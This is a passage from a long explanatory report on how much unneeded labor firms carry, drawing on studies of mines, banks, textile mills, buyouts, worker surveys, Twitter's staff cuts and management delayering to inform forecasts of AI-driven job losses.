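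The argument from elimination would be weak alone, since the effect of any overlooked cause would be attributed to work rules. Comparisons between mines that changed their rules by different amounts support it. Minntac made the most sweeping changes of any unionized Minnesota mine in the 1980s and had the greatest productivity growth. The Reserve mine closed as a union mine and reopened without a union in 1990. Within a few years it produced about four times as much per hour as in 1980, while the other mines produced three times as much or less. The best comparison comes from Australia, where there was no crisis. In July 1986, the new owners of the Robe River mine abruptly scrapped its restrictive work rules. After a few months of conflict with the unions and the regional government, production rose by about 75% in five years and output per hour tripled, so hours worked fell by roughly 40%.

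Some of this gain came from sources other than removing slack. When another Minnesota mine, National, changed its rules in 1993, an industry analyst attributed much of the gain to cutting jobs and "simply expecting more from the people who were left". The data don't separate harder work from better organization. The mines also cut back on preventive maintenance early in the crisis, which made them look more productive than they were. But this can't explain the whole gain, because mines can't put off maintenance forever and Minnesota's output per hour was still 120% above its 1980 level in 1995.

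While the old contracts were in force, the mines needed those repair workers to comply with the work rules, much as a bank needs an anti-money-laundering officer to comply with the law. The workers count as slack only if the mines could have changed the contracts, which almost nobody thought possible before 1980.

Schmitz rejects Stigler's kind of answer, that the idle time was a perk. If workers wanted free time, there was no reason for rules that also left the machines idle, which he describes as money "being flushed down the toilet". He suggests that the two sides couldn't agree on how to divide the savings, or didn't trust each other to keep a deal. Greenwood and Weiss (2013) later formally modeled the case in *Mining Surplus*, in which weak competition had left a surplus for owners and unions to share.

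### Gaps between similar firms

The mines had been sheltered from competition for a century, so they may have been unusually inefficient. Economists compare firms within an industry to see whether large differences in productivity are common. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reported that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs.

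If all of that gap were slack, the weaker plant could do without nearly half of its inputs. But Stigler's unmeasured inputs matter most here. *X-Efficiency* (2014), a post about Perelman's article on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It, lists other reasons rivals differ, including location, equipment age, worker skills and changes in demand. The gap could also understate slack, since the best plant may have some too.

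Economists who measure X-efficiency use a version of the same comparison. They estimate the lowest cost at which any firm in the sample produces a given output, and score the others against it. A firm with a score of 0.8 could make the same output with 20% fewer inputs if it matched the best firm. Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, counts about 300 such studies and puts the average score at about 0.8. The studies he describes mostly cover banks and insurers, which makes them more relevant to office work than studies of mines. A review of 130 studies of financial institutions in 21 countries found an average score of 0.77.

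The scores warrant some caution. For US banks, that review found an average of 0.72 with one family of statistical methods and 0.84 with another, so the estimate of waste is 28% or 16% depending on the method. Averages for Chinese banks range from 0.35, in a study of state-owned banks, to 0.97. The score also covers every input, including buildings and borrowed money, so a bank with a low score might have the right number of staff but too many branches.

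Changes over time are a bit more convincing, because a bank's location and customers don't change much from year to year. Greek banks' average score rose from 0.62 in 1993 to 0.90 in 2005, as Greece deregulated and joined the euro. That fits Leibenstein's view that pressure reduces waste. But banks everywhere were also buying computers in those years, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from better software.

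### An experiment in Indian textile mills

*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, describes a similar exercise with a control group, which the ILO advisers lacked. The researchers recruited 17 textile firms near Mumbai and chose at random which plants would get free help from an international consulting firm. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. They then spent four more months at the treated plants only, helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, servicing looms on schedule and tracking yarn stocks.

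Within a year, productivity in the treated plants was 17% higher than it would have been otherwise. The sample is small and covers one industry, but random assignment removes most of the doubts about Leibenstein's cases, including the possibility that only promising plants got help.

The 17% gain came from better quality, smaller stocks and more cloth from the same looms, not from finding that a seventh of the workers were idle. The treated firms opened more plants within three years. The mills had a good deal of X-inefficiency, and fixing it made them grow. A forecaster who read the 17% as surplus staff would have predicted job losses.

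Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners mainly lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would be profitable. That explanation is closer to Stigler's ignorance than to Leibenstein's lack of effort. But about nine years after the experiment, the treated plants, though still well ahead of the control plants, had dropped around half of the practices they had adopted, and ignorance can't explain why a manager gives up a method that works.

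### When private equity buys a firm

Private equity buyouts come closer to a test of ordinary firms. A fund buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and the debt gives the new managers a strong reason to find savings. In *Private Equity, Jobs, and Productivity* (2014), Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues followed 3,200 US firms that private equity funds bought between 1980 and 2005. They compared the firms' 150,000 workplaces with others similar in industry, size, age and past growth.

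If most firms carried a lot of slack, employment should have fallen sharply after they were acquired. Employment at the workplaces the firms already owned fell by 3% relative to the comparison group over two years, and by 6% over five. But the firms also opened and bought other sites, and the net loss including those was less than 1% of initial employment. Productivity rose, mainly because the new owners closed weak sites faster and opened better ones. In the iron ore case, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from inside mines that stayed open.

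The average combines opposite effects in two kinds of buyout. A larger 2019 study by much of the same team, *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, covered buyouts through 2013. In the two years after a buyout, employment fell by 13% relative to similar firms if the company had been listed on the stock market, and rose by 13% if it had been privately held. Output per worker rose by about 8% on average across all buyouts.

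The 13% fall in employment at listed companies is what one would expect if managers there had built up unneeded staff because shareholders were too scattered to stop them, but it doesn't prove that they did. Funds choose which companies to buy, and they may pick listed ones that are already due to shrink in ways that past growth doesn't show. Some of the lost jobs may also have been needed, because a fund that plans to sell in five years has less reason to keep people whose work raises profits only after ten.

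### How much of this applies to an office

None of these studies measures slack in a normal office, but we can estimate how much labor would be surplus if each difference were entirely slack.

| Evidence | Difference in productivity | Inputs not needed, if all of it were slack |
|---|---|---|
| Iron ore mines, 1980s (Schmitz) | About 100% more output per hour | 50% of hours |
| British consulting jobs (Leibenstein) | 53% more output | 35% of labor |
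| Financial institutions (Frantz) | Average score of 0.77 | 23% of all inputs |
| Indian textile mills (Bloom and colleagues) | 17% higher productivity | 15% of all inputs |
| US buyouts (Davis and colleagues) | 8% more output per worker | 7% of staff |

The largest estimates come from the most unusual cases. The iron ore mines had no outside competition for nearly a century and then faced closure. The British firms had called in consultants, which firms seldom do unless they have problems. The buyout figure is the smallest, and the only one that covers thousands of US firms across the economy. It would understate slack if new owners found only part of it in two years, and overstate it if staff worked harder or the new owners invested in better equipment.

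The hypothetical figure of 15% unneeded labor at the 1,000-person firm is therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't make it more likely than 5%. A figure of 50% would need a very good reason. Forecasters would do better to test several values and vary them by type of firm, given the gap between listed and privately held companies.

Office output is harder to measure than a mine's, which could push the figure in either direction. A mine's managers could weigh the ore and see at once that output had held up with half of the staff. Most offices have no comparable measure, so slack may last longer there because nobody can prove that it exists. Needed workers can also be mistaken for slack when nobody can prove what they contribute.

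The US Federal Reserve's check-processing service is the closest example in this literature to an office with countable output. Frantz cites a 1993 study of 47 of its centers that found an average efficiency score of 0.71 for 1979 to 1990. If every center had matched the best, the Fed could have processed the same checks with 29% fewer inputs. But check processing was closer to factory work than most office jobs are, because it relied on machines and its daily volume was easy to count.

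Even large and visible slack can survive if competitive pressure is weak. Schmitz notes that the biggest American railroads kept their restrictive work rules through the deregulation of the 1980s, when truckers and other railroads could compete more freely. He takes this as a sign that the pressure on them was never very great. In the car industry, work rules loosened mainly in the plants that faced foreign imports. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a firm with a lot of slack will cut it soon, even if cutting it would be easy.

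## Do white-collar jobs persist when they are not needed?

In March 2026 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that "essentially, every large company is overstaffed." He estimated that they are overstaffed by at least 25%, most of them by 50% and many by 75%, according to Angelo (2026), in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*. These figures are far higher than the factory and buyout studies support. Andreessen thinks AI has given these companies a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs that really come from overhiring.

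His percentages could mean two things. If he was comparing current staff with the number needed, a firm with 125 people for the work of 100 is overstaffed by 25%, and a fifth of its staff are unneeded. His three figures then correspond to 20%, 33% and 43% of current staff. If he meant shares of current staff, many large companies could lay off three out of four people and produce as much as before.

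He offered no data for either version. In the interview, which Versolexis has transcribed, he gave three reasons: interest rates rose quickly from zero to 5%, companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and they lost discipline when staff went remote. Higher interest rates may explain why companies started cutting jobs, but they don't show that anyone was idle. A project that pays off in ten years can be worth staffing when interest rates are zero but not when they are 5%, even if everyone on it is busy.

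Overhiring is better support for Andreessen's figures, but it can't easily account for numbers that high. Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021. Even if it had needed none of the new people, only half of its staff would have been surplus. A company would have to quadruple its workforce while its needs stayed the same for overhiring alone to make 75% of its staff surplus. Any slack that overhiring doesn't explain would have to predate the pandemic, and Andreessen gave no evidence of older slack.

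He also has money at stake. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, manages more than $90 billion and has invested in AI companies such as ElevenLabs. In March 2026 it backed Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents, according to Fortune. He has long sat on the board of Meta, which was reportedly planning large layoffs at the time. An investor in AI benefits if the public blames layoffs on overhiring, but he would also benefit if customers believed that AI could replace many office workers. He said that AI had not been good enough until December 2025 to do the jobs companies were cutting. His interests don't clearly favor one answer, but they are a good reason to look for other evidence.

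### Why office slack is hard to measure

Office workers usually produce things together. A contract with a new customer may involve a salesperson, a pricing analyst, a lawyer and someone who checks the customer's credit, and nobody can say what share of the sale each of them produced. The company could probably still sign the contract without any one of the lawyer, the analyst or the credit check, and it might even sign faster, but it couldn't necessarily do without all three.

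The lag between office work and its results makes it harder to tell whether a job is needed. The harm from canceling a training program appears over several years as slightly worse work, which managers can blame on many other things.

Work that prevents losses is the hardest to judge. Suppose a company spends $1.5 million a year on a fraud team, and without the team it would have a 5% chance each year of losing $50 million. That is an expected loss of $2.5 million a year, so the team is worth its cost. But if the company disbanded the team, it would have a 77% chance of avoiding such a loss for the next five years, in which case most people would conclude that the team had been unnecessary. An unnecessary team can exploit the same uncertainty by taking credit for years without a large loss.

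Sometimes the loss falls on people outside the company. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, gives the example of social media platforms with few trust and safety staff, where the burden of dealing with abuse tends to shift to the users who suffer it. The platform's accounts would show the savings on staff but not this burden.

### Asking the workers

Even if managers can't tell which jobs are unnecessary, the people doing them may be able to. The anthropologist David Graeber argued this in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book. He defined a "bullshit job" as one so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the person who holds it can't justify it, but has to pretend otherwise. He thought such jobs were most common among professionals, administrators and managers. In his view, they were multiplying because the rich increasingly made money from finance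 instead of production, and hired retinues to maintain their power and prestige.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, reviewed Graeber's evidence. Much of it came from people who had read his essay and written to him, so they were not a random sample. His main numbers came from two polls. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world, and in a Dutch poll 40% said their job wasn't meaningful.

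Graeber then claimed that the true share of pointless jobs was over half. He argued that 37% of the remaining 63% of jobs exist only to support the pointless ones, such as cleaning the offices of a useless department, which would bring the total to 60%. Soffia and colleagues object that if workers are the best judges of their own jobs, as Graeber insisted, the original 37% already includes any cleaner who considers their job pointless. Graeber also cited a report that US office workers spent 46% of their time on email, administrative tasks, interruptions and wasteful meetings, but email can be useful work.

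Other researchers have used surveys with better samples or more detailed questions. *Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and Van Lent, used the International Social Survey Program, which asks people in many countries the same questions. Soffia and colleagues used the European Working Conditions Survey, whose interviewers visit people at home. The sociologist Simon Walo used a US survey, as the University of Zurich describes in *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*. All figures below are from 2015.

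| Survey | Who answered | Question or statement | Share who saw their job as useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | UK workers | Whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Walo | 1,811 US workers | How often their work gives them a feeling of having a positive impact on community and society, and of doing useful work | 19% ("never" or "rarely") |
| Dur and Van Lent | Over 27,000 workers in 37 countries | "My job is useful to society" | 8% (disagreed) |
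| Soffia and colleagues | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries | How often they have the feeling of doing useful work | 4.8% ("never" or "rarely") |

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. In Britain the share was 37% in the YouGov poll and 10% in Dur and Van Lent's data, and for Britain and Ireland together it was 5.6% in the European survey. These figures are for the same year, so differences in the jobs themselves can't explain such large gaps. Someone who sells garden furniture could reasonably say that the job is useful but contributes nothing meaningful to the world. The results also depend on how researchers count people who aren't sure. Another 17% of Dur and Van Lent's respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, and if they all had doubts about their jobs, the total would be 25%.

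The European data also contradict Graeber on which jobs people find useless. Only 1.9% of business and administration professionals and 2.8% of general clerks rarely or never felt that their work was useful, compared with 8.1% of cleaners and 15.2% of laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Even in the YouGov poll, manual workers were more likely than office workers to say their job contributed nothing. The share of European workers who rarely or never felt that their work was useful also fell, from more than 7% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. Soffia and colleagues think people find their work useless mainly because of bad management and unpleasant workplaces, a view they base on Marx's idea of alienation.

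Walo's results are more favorable to Graeber. Among people with equally routine work, equal autonomy and equally good managers, those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to call their job socially useless. Managers and office assistants were also more likely to do so, by a smaller margin. Walo told PsyPost (2023) that he had not expected the occupations on Graeber's list to all rank highest.

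Both results could be right. Office workers generally have more freedom and better conditions than laborers, and people with good conditions are more likely to feel useful. Soffia and colleagues didn't adjust for this advantage, so it counts in favor of office jobs in their comparison. Walo adjusted for it and found that office workers then had a lower opinion of the work itself. But his sample is small for 21 types of job, and the answers come from a single point in time, so they can't establish what caused that opinion.

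### A useless job can be useful to the firm

Even a perfect survey of how useful people feel would not measure slack, because slack depends on what the firm needs. An insurance agent who sells people policies they don't need may think the job does society no good, but the firm needs the agent to make those sales. Among Dur and Van Lent's respondents, 11% of workers in business and 3% in the public sector considered their job socially useless. The share was over 14% among finance managers, among sales, marketing and public relations professionals, and among sales and purchasing agents. Many of these people bring in revenue, so their employers may have good reason to keep them even if their jobs are socially useless.

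Workers can also underestimate how useful their work is. An assembler who fits the same part all day may never see the finished machine, and a clerk who files safety certificates may never hear that one of them mattered in a lawsuit.

Asking people whether their jobs are useless can also miss slack that exists, and this mistake is probably more important for estimating slack. Suppose an insurer has ten claims clerks and enough claims for eight. All ten process real claims and would truthfully say that their work is useful. The share of useless jobs in a survey would be zero, although the insurer has 25% more clerks than it needs. Graeber's method could find an employee whose report nobody reads, but it would miss this slack because it is spread across all ten clerks.

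Dur and Van Lent looked for a connection between useless jobs and slack. If firms hoard labor in recessions, more people should have little to do and feel useless when the economy is weak. The share who felt useless was about half a percentage point higher when the gap between an economy's actual and potential output was one standard deviation worse. The relationship is weak (p = 0.07) and draws on several rounds of the survey. *Corrigendum*, a later correction, reports coding errors that affect some results from earlier rounds, but none based on 2015 alone. Dur and Van Lent found no link between feeling useless and strict job protection laws, which should keep unneeded people in their jobs, or the quality of management in manufacturing.

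Dur and Van Lent say they can't tell from workers' opinions whether society wastes a lot of labor. The surveys therefore can't confirm Andreessen's figures, but low percentages don't refute them either.

### Managers who avoid hard decisions

A better approach is to look at what managers do when they are under less pressure. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studies US manufacturers that had become harder to take over. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them, so the threat gives managers a reason to keep costs down.

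Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed laws that weakened this threat. For three to five years, unless the board had agreed beforehand, a hostile buyer could not merge with the company, sell its assets or do other deals that buyers commonly used to pay for takeovers. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants were. This let the researchers compare, for example, two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and the other by a company incorporated in California, which never passed one. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had new protection from takeovers.

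Bertrand and Mullainathan tracked the plants of about 1,000 companies from 1976 to 1995. After a law passed, protected companies closed fewer old plants. About 9% of plants normally closed or changed hands each year, and that rate fell by about two percentage points. The companies also opened or bought fewer plants, by a similar amount. Their plants fell by more than one place out of 100 in their industries' productivity rankings. Return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points, although this result nearly disappeared in one check. Production workers' pay rose by about 1%.

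White-collar staff did better, with average pay rising by about 4% and employment by roughly 8 to 11% in head offices and other administrative sites. The companies' manufacturing workforce did not grow. Because managers avoided opening plants as much as closing them, Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that most weren't trying to build empires. They seemed to want a quiet life, without union fights, layoffs or risky new projects. The exception was head office, where top managers acquired "a large and very well paid white-collar staff".

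If the companies needed none of the additional office staff, about 8 to 10% of the people in those offices were slack. That includes only the slack that came from weakening one kind of pressure, and the offices presumably had some already. But the estimate is imprecise. The 8% figure adjusts for company sales, and its margin of error runs from no increase to nearly 19%. The office data were also worse than the plant data. The Census Bureau collected them only every five years, and they didn't include the offices' locations, so Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't rule out local causes. For plant closures and production workers' pay, they could check that little had changed before the laws passed, but the office data were too sparse for that.

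Some of the new staff may also have been useful. A head office could have hired lawyers and accountants to do work that the plants used to do, or that would bring benefits later. But the plants' productivity fell, most of all two or more years after the laws passed, which makes this less likely. Studies also disagree on whether the laws made takeovers rarer, though Bertrand and Mullainathan's explanation requires only that managers felt safer.

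Unneeded office jobs may persist because managers prefer a quiet life. A manager who cuts ten jobs has to choose the people, tell them and work with their angry colleagues, while most of the savings go to shareholders. Leibenstein's point about light pressure applies equally to the ten claims clerks and to the analyst whose report nobody reads, and it may apply especially to cuts among a manager's own colleagues.

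### Twitter after October 2022

A new owner sometimes makes deep staff cuts all at once. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By April 2023 the staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, according to Musk's interview with the BBC (2023). This 81% reduction was larger than even Andreessen's highest figure, and generative AI could hardly have been doing the work of the people who left.

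Elon Musk said that Twitter faced a negative cash flow of $3 billion and would go bankrupt unless it cut costs at once, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter has shed more than 6,000 employees*. He didn't say that those employees had been idle, and a company facing bankruptcy may cut people it needs.

Twitter kept running, contrary to any prediction that it would collapse within weeks. People could still post and read, and Musk's interview with the BBC went out live on the platform's own audio service. Much of the work of running an established platform is done by software that earlier employees wrote, which keeps working for some time with little attention. The iron ore mines similarly looked more productive while they were postponing maintenance.

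Other parts of Twitter's work suffered. Musk called the shutdown of one of its server centers "catastrophic", according to *Elon Musk reveals the ‘biggest crisis’ he’s faced* (Gordon, 2023). Closing a server center cuts equipment, so by itself it is weak evidence about staffing, though a larger team might have handled it better.

The cuts to safety work are better documented because Australia's regulator required the company to report them. Twitter, by then renamed X, said it had cut its global trust and safety staff by a third, its directly employed moderators by more than half, and its public policy staff by almost 80%, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. It had 279 safety engineers when Musk took over and 55 by the following May, according to ACS, Australia's professional association for technology workers. During the same period,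 the company restored more than 6,100 previously banned accounts in Australia.

These people did work that the old Twitter considered part of its service. If a platform removes less abuse, it produces less than before, so not all of the lost jobs were slack, which is defined relative to a firm's current output. One could reply that Musk wanted a different product with fewer rules. In that case the company needed fewer people because its product had changed, not because it had too many people for the old one.

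Musk soon thought that the cuts had gone too far, or at least that the company needed more people. "We absolutely need to hire people," he said in May 2023, and he was open to rehiring some of those who had left, according to Fortune (2023). The investor Keith Rabois had said in March that Twitter was an extreme example, and that the big technology companies were watching it to decide how and where to cut their own staff.

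Twitter's revenue is a poor test of whether the company needed the staff it cut, because too much else changed. *Elon Musk defends jobs bloodbath at Twitter* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Musk scared away advertisers and that the purchase added $1.5 billion a year in debt costs. A fall in advertising revenue could come from his own posts, looser rules, or the loss of moderators and of the sales staff who looked after advertisers. Only the staff losses are effects of the job cuts, and they can't be separated from the other causes in the company's total revenue. Profit is also a poor test, because cutting 6,500 salaries raises it right away whether or not the people were needed.

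If half of Twitter's output disappeared with the staff, to take an illustrative figure, producing all of it might have taken about 3,000 people rather than 1,500, and the slack would have been 62% instead of 81%. Even this assumes that the remaining 1,500 weren't working unusually long hours or postponing work that someone would have to do later. The case is good evidence that one technology company could keep its main service going for months with far fewer people, but it doesn't provide a percentage that a forecaster could apply to a bank.

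### How wide the range is

For a typical large firm, the evidence is consistent with anywhere from about 5% to about 25% of office staff being unneeded. The low end is a little below what the buyout studies imply and well within the margin of error for the offices that Bertrand and Mullainathan studied. The high end is close to the 23% gap found in efficiency studies of financial institutions, and it assumes that all of that gap is waste. Neither end is a statistical limit. Some firms may have almost no slack, and a firm that doubled its staff during the pandemic could have more than 25%. Andreessen's lowest figure fits within this range, but for a typical firm his two higher ones have little support beyond his own experience and the example of companies like Twitter.

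The range is wide enough to change a forecast about AI. In a firm with 1,000 office staff, it amounts to between 50 and 250 unneeded people. Suppose AI then saves a tenth of the needed work, and the firm cuts everyone it no longer needs. With 5% slack, it cuts 145 jobs, and AI has taken over the work of 95 of them, or about two-thirds. With 25% slack, it cuts 325 jobs, and AI has taken over the work of only 75, or less than a quarter.

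## What happens when firms remove layers of management?

When executives promise to cut bloat, they often mean managers. ASML said it wanted to get rid of inefficient layers, and Amazon said it wanted fewer of them. Removing levels of management between the top of a firm and its front line is usually called delayering. Firms were doing it decades before generative AI, and economists have studied how often it happened and what followed. Forecasters of AI's effect on managers therefore have a record of cuts that AI can't have caused.

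Delayering usually goes with a wider span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. A firm with 10,000 frontline staff and five direct reports per manager would need 2,000 managers to supervise the staff, 400 to supervise those managers, and so on up to the chief executive, for a total of about 2,500 managers in six layers. With eight direct reports per manager, it would need about 1,430 managers in five layers. The firm would employ 9% fewer people in total, with the same number of frontline staff. Whether the 1,070 lost managers were slack depends on what work they did and whether a manager with eight reports can still do it.

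### Why firms have layers

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano offered an influential explanation of why firms have layers of management. In his model, knowledge is expensive to acquire, so firms avoid teaching it to more people than necessary. Frontline workers learn to solve the most common problems. They take other problems to a manager, who knows about rarer ones, and the manager passes the hardest ones further up. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy. In a call center, an agent can reset a password, a team leader can approve an unusual refund, and a director knows what to do when a customer threatens to sue. Training every agent to deal with lawsuits would be a waste, because most would never face one.

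The managers in this model produce nothing themselves, but the firm needs them. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that dividing work this way raises the output of law offices by at least 30%, compared with offices where lawyers don't specialize by level. That is a large gain from a layer an outsider might take for overhead, though it is probably larger in law than in most industries because clients pay directly for rare expertise.

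Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, work with a version that has only workers and managers. Let F be the share of problems that workers can solve alone, and h the share of a manager's time that one worker would take up by asking about every problem. Each worker then takes up h × (1 − F) of a manager's time, so

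span of control = 1 / [h × (1 − F)]

The firm chooses how much its workers should know. It should keep training them as long as the training costs less than the questions it prevents, which means stopping where

a = h × f × m

Here, a is the cost of teaching a worker one more kind of problem, f is how often that problem comes up, and m is the cost of a manager's time, including the manager's own training. Workers learn the common problems first, so f falls as they learn more.

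If a falls because workers can look things up more easily, firms benefit from letting them handle rarer problems. Workers then ask fewer questions, so each manager can supervise more of them. If h falls because asking has become quicker, firms benefit from teaching workers less and having them ask more. Decisions then move up to managers, and the number of workers per manager could rise or fall.

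For example, suppose h = 0.5 and workers solve 80% of problems alone (F = 80%). Each worker then takes up a tenth of a manager's time, so the span is 10, and 1,000 workers need 100 managers. If a search tool raises F to 90%, the span rises to 20 and the firm needs only 50 managers. If the firm instead buys a chat system that halves the time each question takes, the span also rises to 20 at first. But because questions now take less time, the firm may start hiring people who can solve only 60% of problems alone, which brings the span back to 10. The firm then needs 100 managers again, and they answer twice as many questions as before.

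Bloom and colleagues give two examples from outside business. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they have better access to medical information. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace themselves, but they now make few important decisions because their governments can reach them instantly.

The researchers tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturers in the US and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how many people reported to them, how much they could invest without permission from head office, and who set the pace of work on the shop floor. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers. The researchers then matched the answers to a commercial database of the software each firm used.

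The results mostly fit the theory. Plant managers had more freedom at firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks, staff and finances. Where workers had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, they made more of their own decisions and plant managers had more direct reports. Plant managers had less freedom at firms with intranets. Intranets had no clear effect on workers' freedom in the main results. They also had no clear effect on the number of direct reports, for which the theory makes no definite prediction.

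Firms that planned to decentralize might have bought different software for that reason. To check, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software company SAP is based, because firms nearby were more likely to adopt resource planning systems. For intranets, they used differences in telecoms prices between countries. Both estimated effects were larger with these methods, though the researchers admit the methods had less statistical power than they wanted.

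A 60% increase in the use of design and manufacturing software was associated with spans of control only 0.4% wider, so a firm with 1,000 managers would have needed about four fewer. The effect was small partly because few plants had the software to begin with, but nothing in these results suggests that the technology of the early 2000s could have caused large cuts in management by itself.

### Where AI fits in the model

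Generative AI could make it easier both to acquire knowledge and to communicate. An assistant that tells a claims clerk how to handle an unusual policy would move decisions down to the clerk. A tool that summarizes every team's messages daily for a vice president would move decisions up. Middle managers could lose their jobs either way, which may be why *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the pressure to replace people with AI can be greatest in the middle of a hierarchy.

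Another theoretical paper, *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), predicts that spans will get narrower before they get wider. If AI takes over simple frontline tasks, a firm needs fewer workers, but the hard cases still need as much expert attention, so there are more experts per worker. If the firm hires less skilled workers because AI helps them, they run into more problems they can't handle. Spans widen only when AI is good enough to reduce the number of questions workers bring to experts. If a firm flattens its hierarchy before then, it risks having too few people to check quality and deal with exceptions.

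There may also be a limit to how far spans can widen. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), a paper by a Microsoft researcher, models the time a manager spends on each worker as a mix of routine coordination, which AI can reduce, and important decisions that nobody can easily test in advance. If each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time, including 4% for these decisions, even perfect AI can't widen the span beyond 25 workers per manager. The firm in the earlier example, with 100 managers for 1,000 workers, would still need 40 managers.

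Farach assumed the limit and didn't measure it. He cites a benchmark in which AI models had to choose between ways of continuing a piece of work. They chose correctly 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% when finding it would take substantial further work. This suggests that such decisions are hard for current AI, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much of a manager's week they take up.

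### Delayering before generative AI

Large American companies had already become much flatter by the end of the 1990s. According to *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 of them over the period 1986 to 1998 and found that chief executives had gained direct reports and had fewer layers between them and division heads. The data cover only the top of each company, so they don't show what happened to team leaders and office managers.

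Competition was part of the cause. Guadalupe and Wulf (2008), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used similar data for 1986 to 1999 and found that firms removed positions between the chief executive and the division managers when trade liberalization exposed them to more competition. Bertrand and Mullainathan found nearly the reverse, that head offices grew when takeover laws relaxed the pressure on managers. Together, the two studies make it likely that some of the layers were slack. But a firm facing more competition may also need faster decisions, and a layer that slows them may no longer be worth its cost, even if everyone in it was busy.

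Companies that flattened removed middle managers while adding specialists at the top. *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (Guadalupe, Li and Wulf, 2012) found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive doubled from the mid-1980s. Most of the added managers ran a function, such as finance or marketing, for the whole company, and few were general managers of a business. Wulf later concluded that flattening can leave more control and decision-making at the top, although companies usually promised the opposite. That would fit Garicano's model if easier communication was the main change, but it would also fit executives simply wanting more control.

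The French study, by Caliendo and colleagues, covers far more firms. It uses mandatory reports from manufacturers that produced about 90% of the sector's value added between 2002 and 2007. The researchers sorted employees into up to four layers by occupation: clerks and manual workers, supervisors, senior staff, and owners or directors who draw a wage. They counted a firm as dropping a layer if it had someone in one of these groups one year and nobody in it the next.

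In an average year, 13.7% of firms dropped at least one layer and 12.7% added at least one. Firms with more layers were more likely to drop one. A year later, 22.7% of firms with all four layers had fewer, compared with 10.7% of those with two. The average number of layers fell from 2.60 to 2.51 over the whole period.

The table gives the average one-year change, after removing the trend across all firms. The figures are log changes, which are close to percentage changes when small.

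| | Dropped a layer | Kept the same layers | Added a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 13.7% | 73.7% | 12.7% |
| Hours worked | −6.6% | +0.3% | +5.5% |
| Value added | −4.1% | +0.1% | +4.0% |
| Average hourly wage in the firm | +0.6% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Average hourly wage in the layers that existed in both years | +12.2% | −0.2% | −12.2% |

Firms that dropped a layer were mostly shrinking. Their value added had grown more slowly than at similar firms for two years before the change, so they probably removed the layer because falling demand had left them too small to need it. For a displacement forecast, this is a drop in needed labor from causes other than AI.

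Hours fell by more than value added, so value added per hour rose by about 2.5% compared with the trend. Any gain from removing slack would show up in this small increase, but the increase could also come from firms dropping their least profitable products. Value added also depends on prices, so it doesn't measure only how much people produced.

The rise in wages came mostly from changes in who worked at the firm, rather than from raises for existing employees. When a firm loses a layer of managers, the people below have to solve more problems themselves, so the firm needs people who know more and pays them more. A forecaster who counts only the managers' salaries will therefore overstate what a firm saves by removing them. The average wage across the firm barely changed, because higher pay in the remaining layers offset the loss of well-paid managers.

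These firms are much smaller than Amazon. Even those with four layers averaged 211,000 hours of work a year, or roughly 130 full-time employees. In a firm that small, a layer can be one person. If the only supervisor resigns in December and the replacement starts more than a year later, the firm drops a layer and then adds one, even though it never changed how it meant to be organized.

### Did delayering make firms more productive?

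Larger firms tend to have more layers, and the data seem to support keeping them. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, worked out the structure of more than 3,100 US public companies from the online resumes of 7 million employees. If people often move from one role to another but rarely back, the method ranks the second role higher. It then groups roles of similar rank into layers. The average company had ten layers.

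Companies with more layers of management had higher profits relative to their assets and sales, and their share prices were less volatile. They also produced more patents, though not better ones, but they had higher overheads and less revenue per employee. Whether these companies appear to have too many managers therefore depends on whether they are judged by revenue per employee or by profit.

The evidence doesn't prove either explanation. Profitable companies can afford managers they don't need, as Cyert and March would have expected, in which case profit would be a cause of the extra layers. Ewens and Giroud think specialist managers make a company steadier by solving problems, which fits the lower volatility, but a company with a steady business may also be under less pressure to cut staff.

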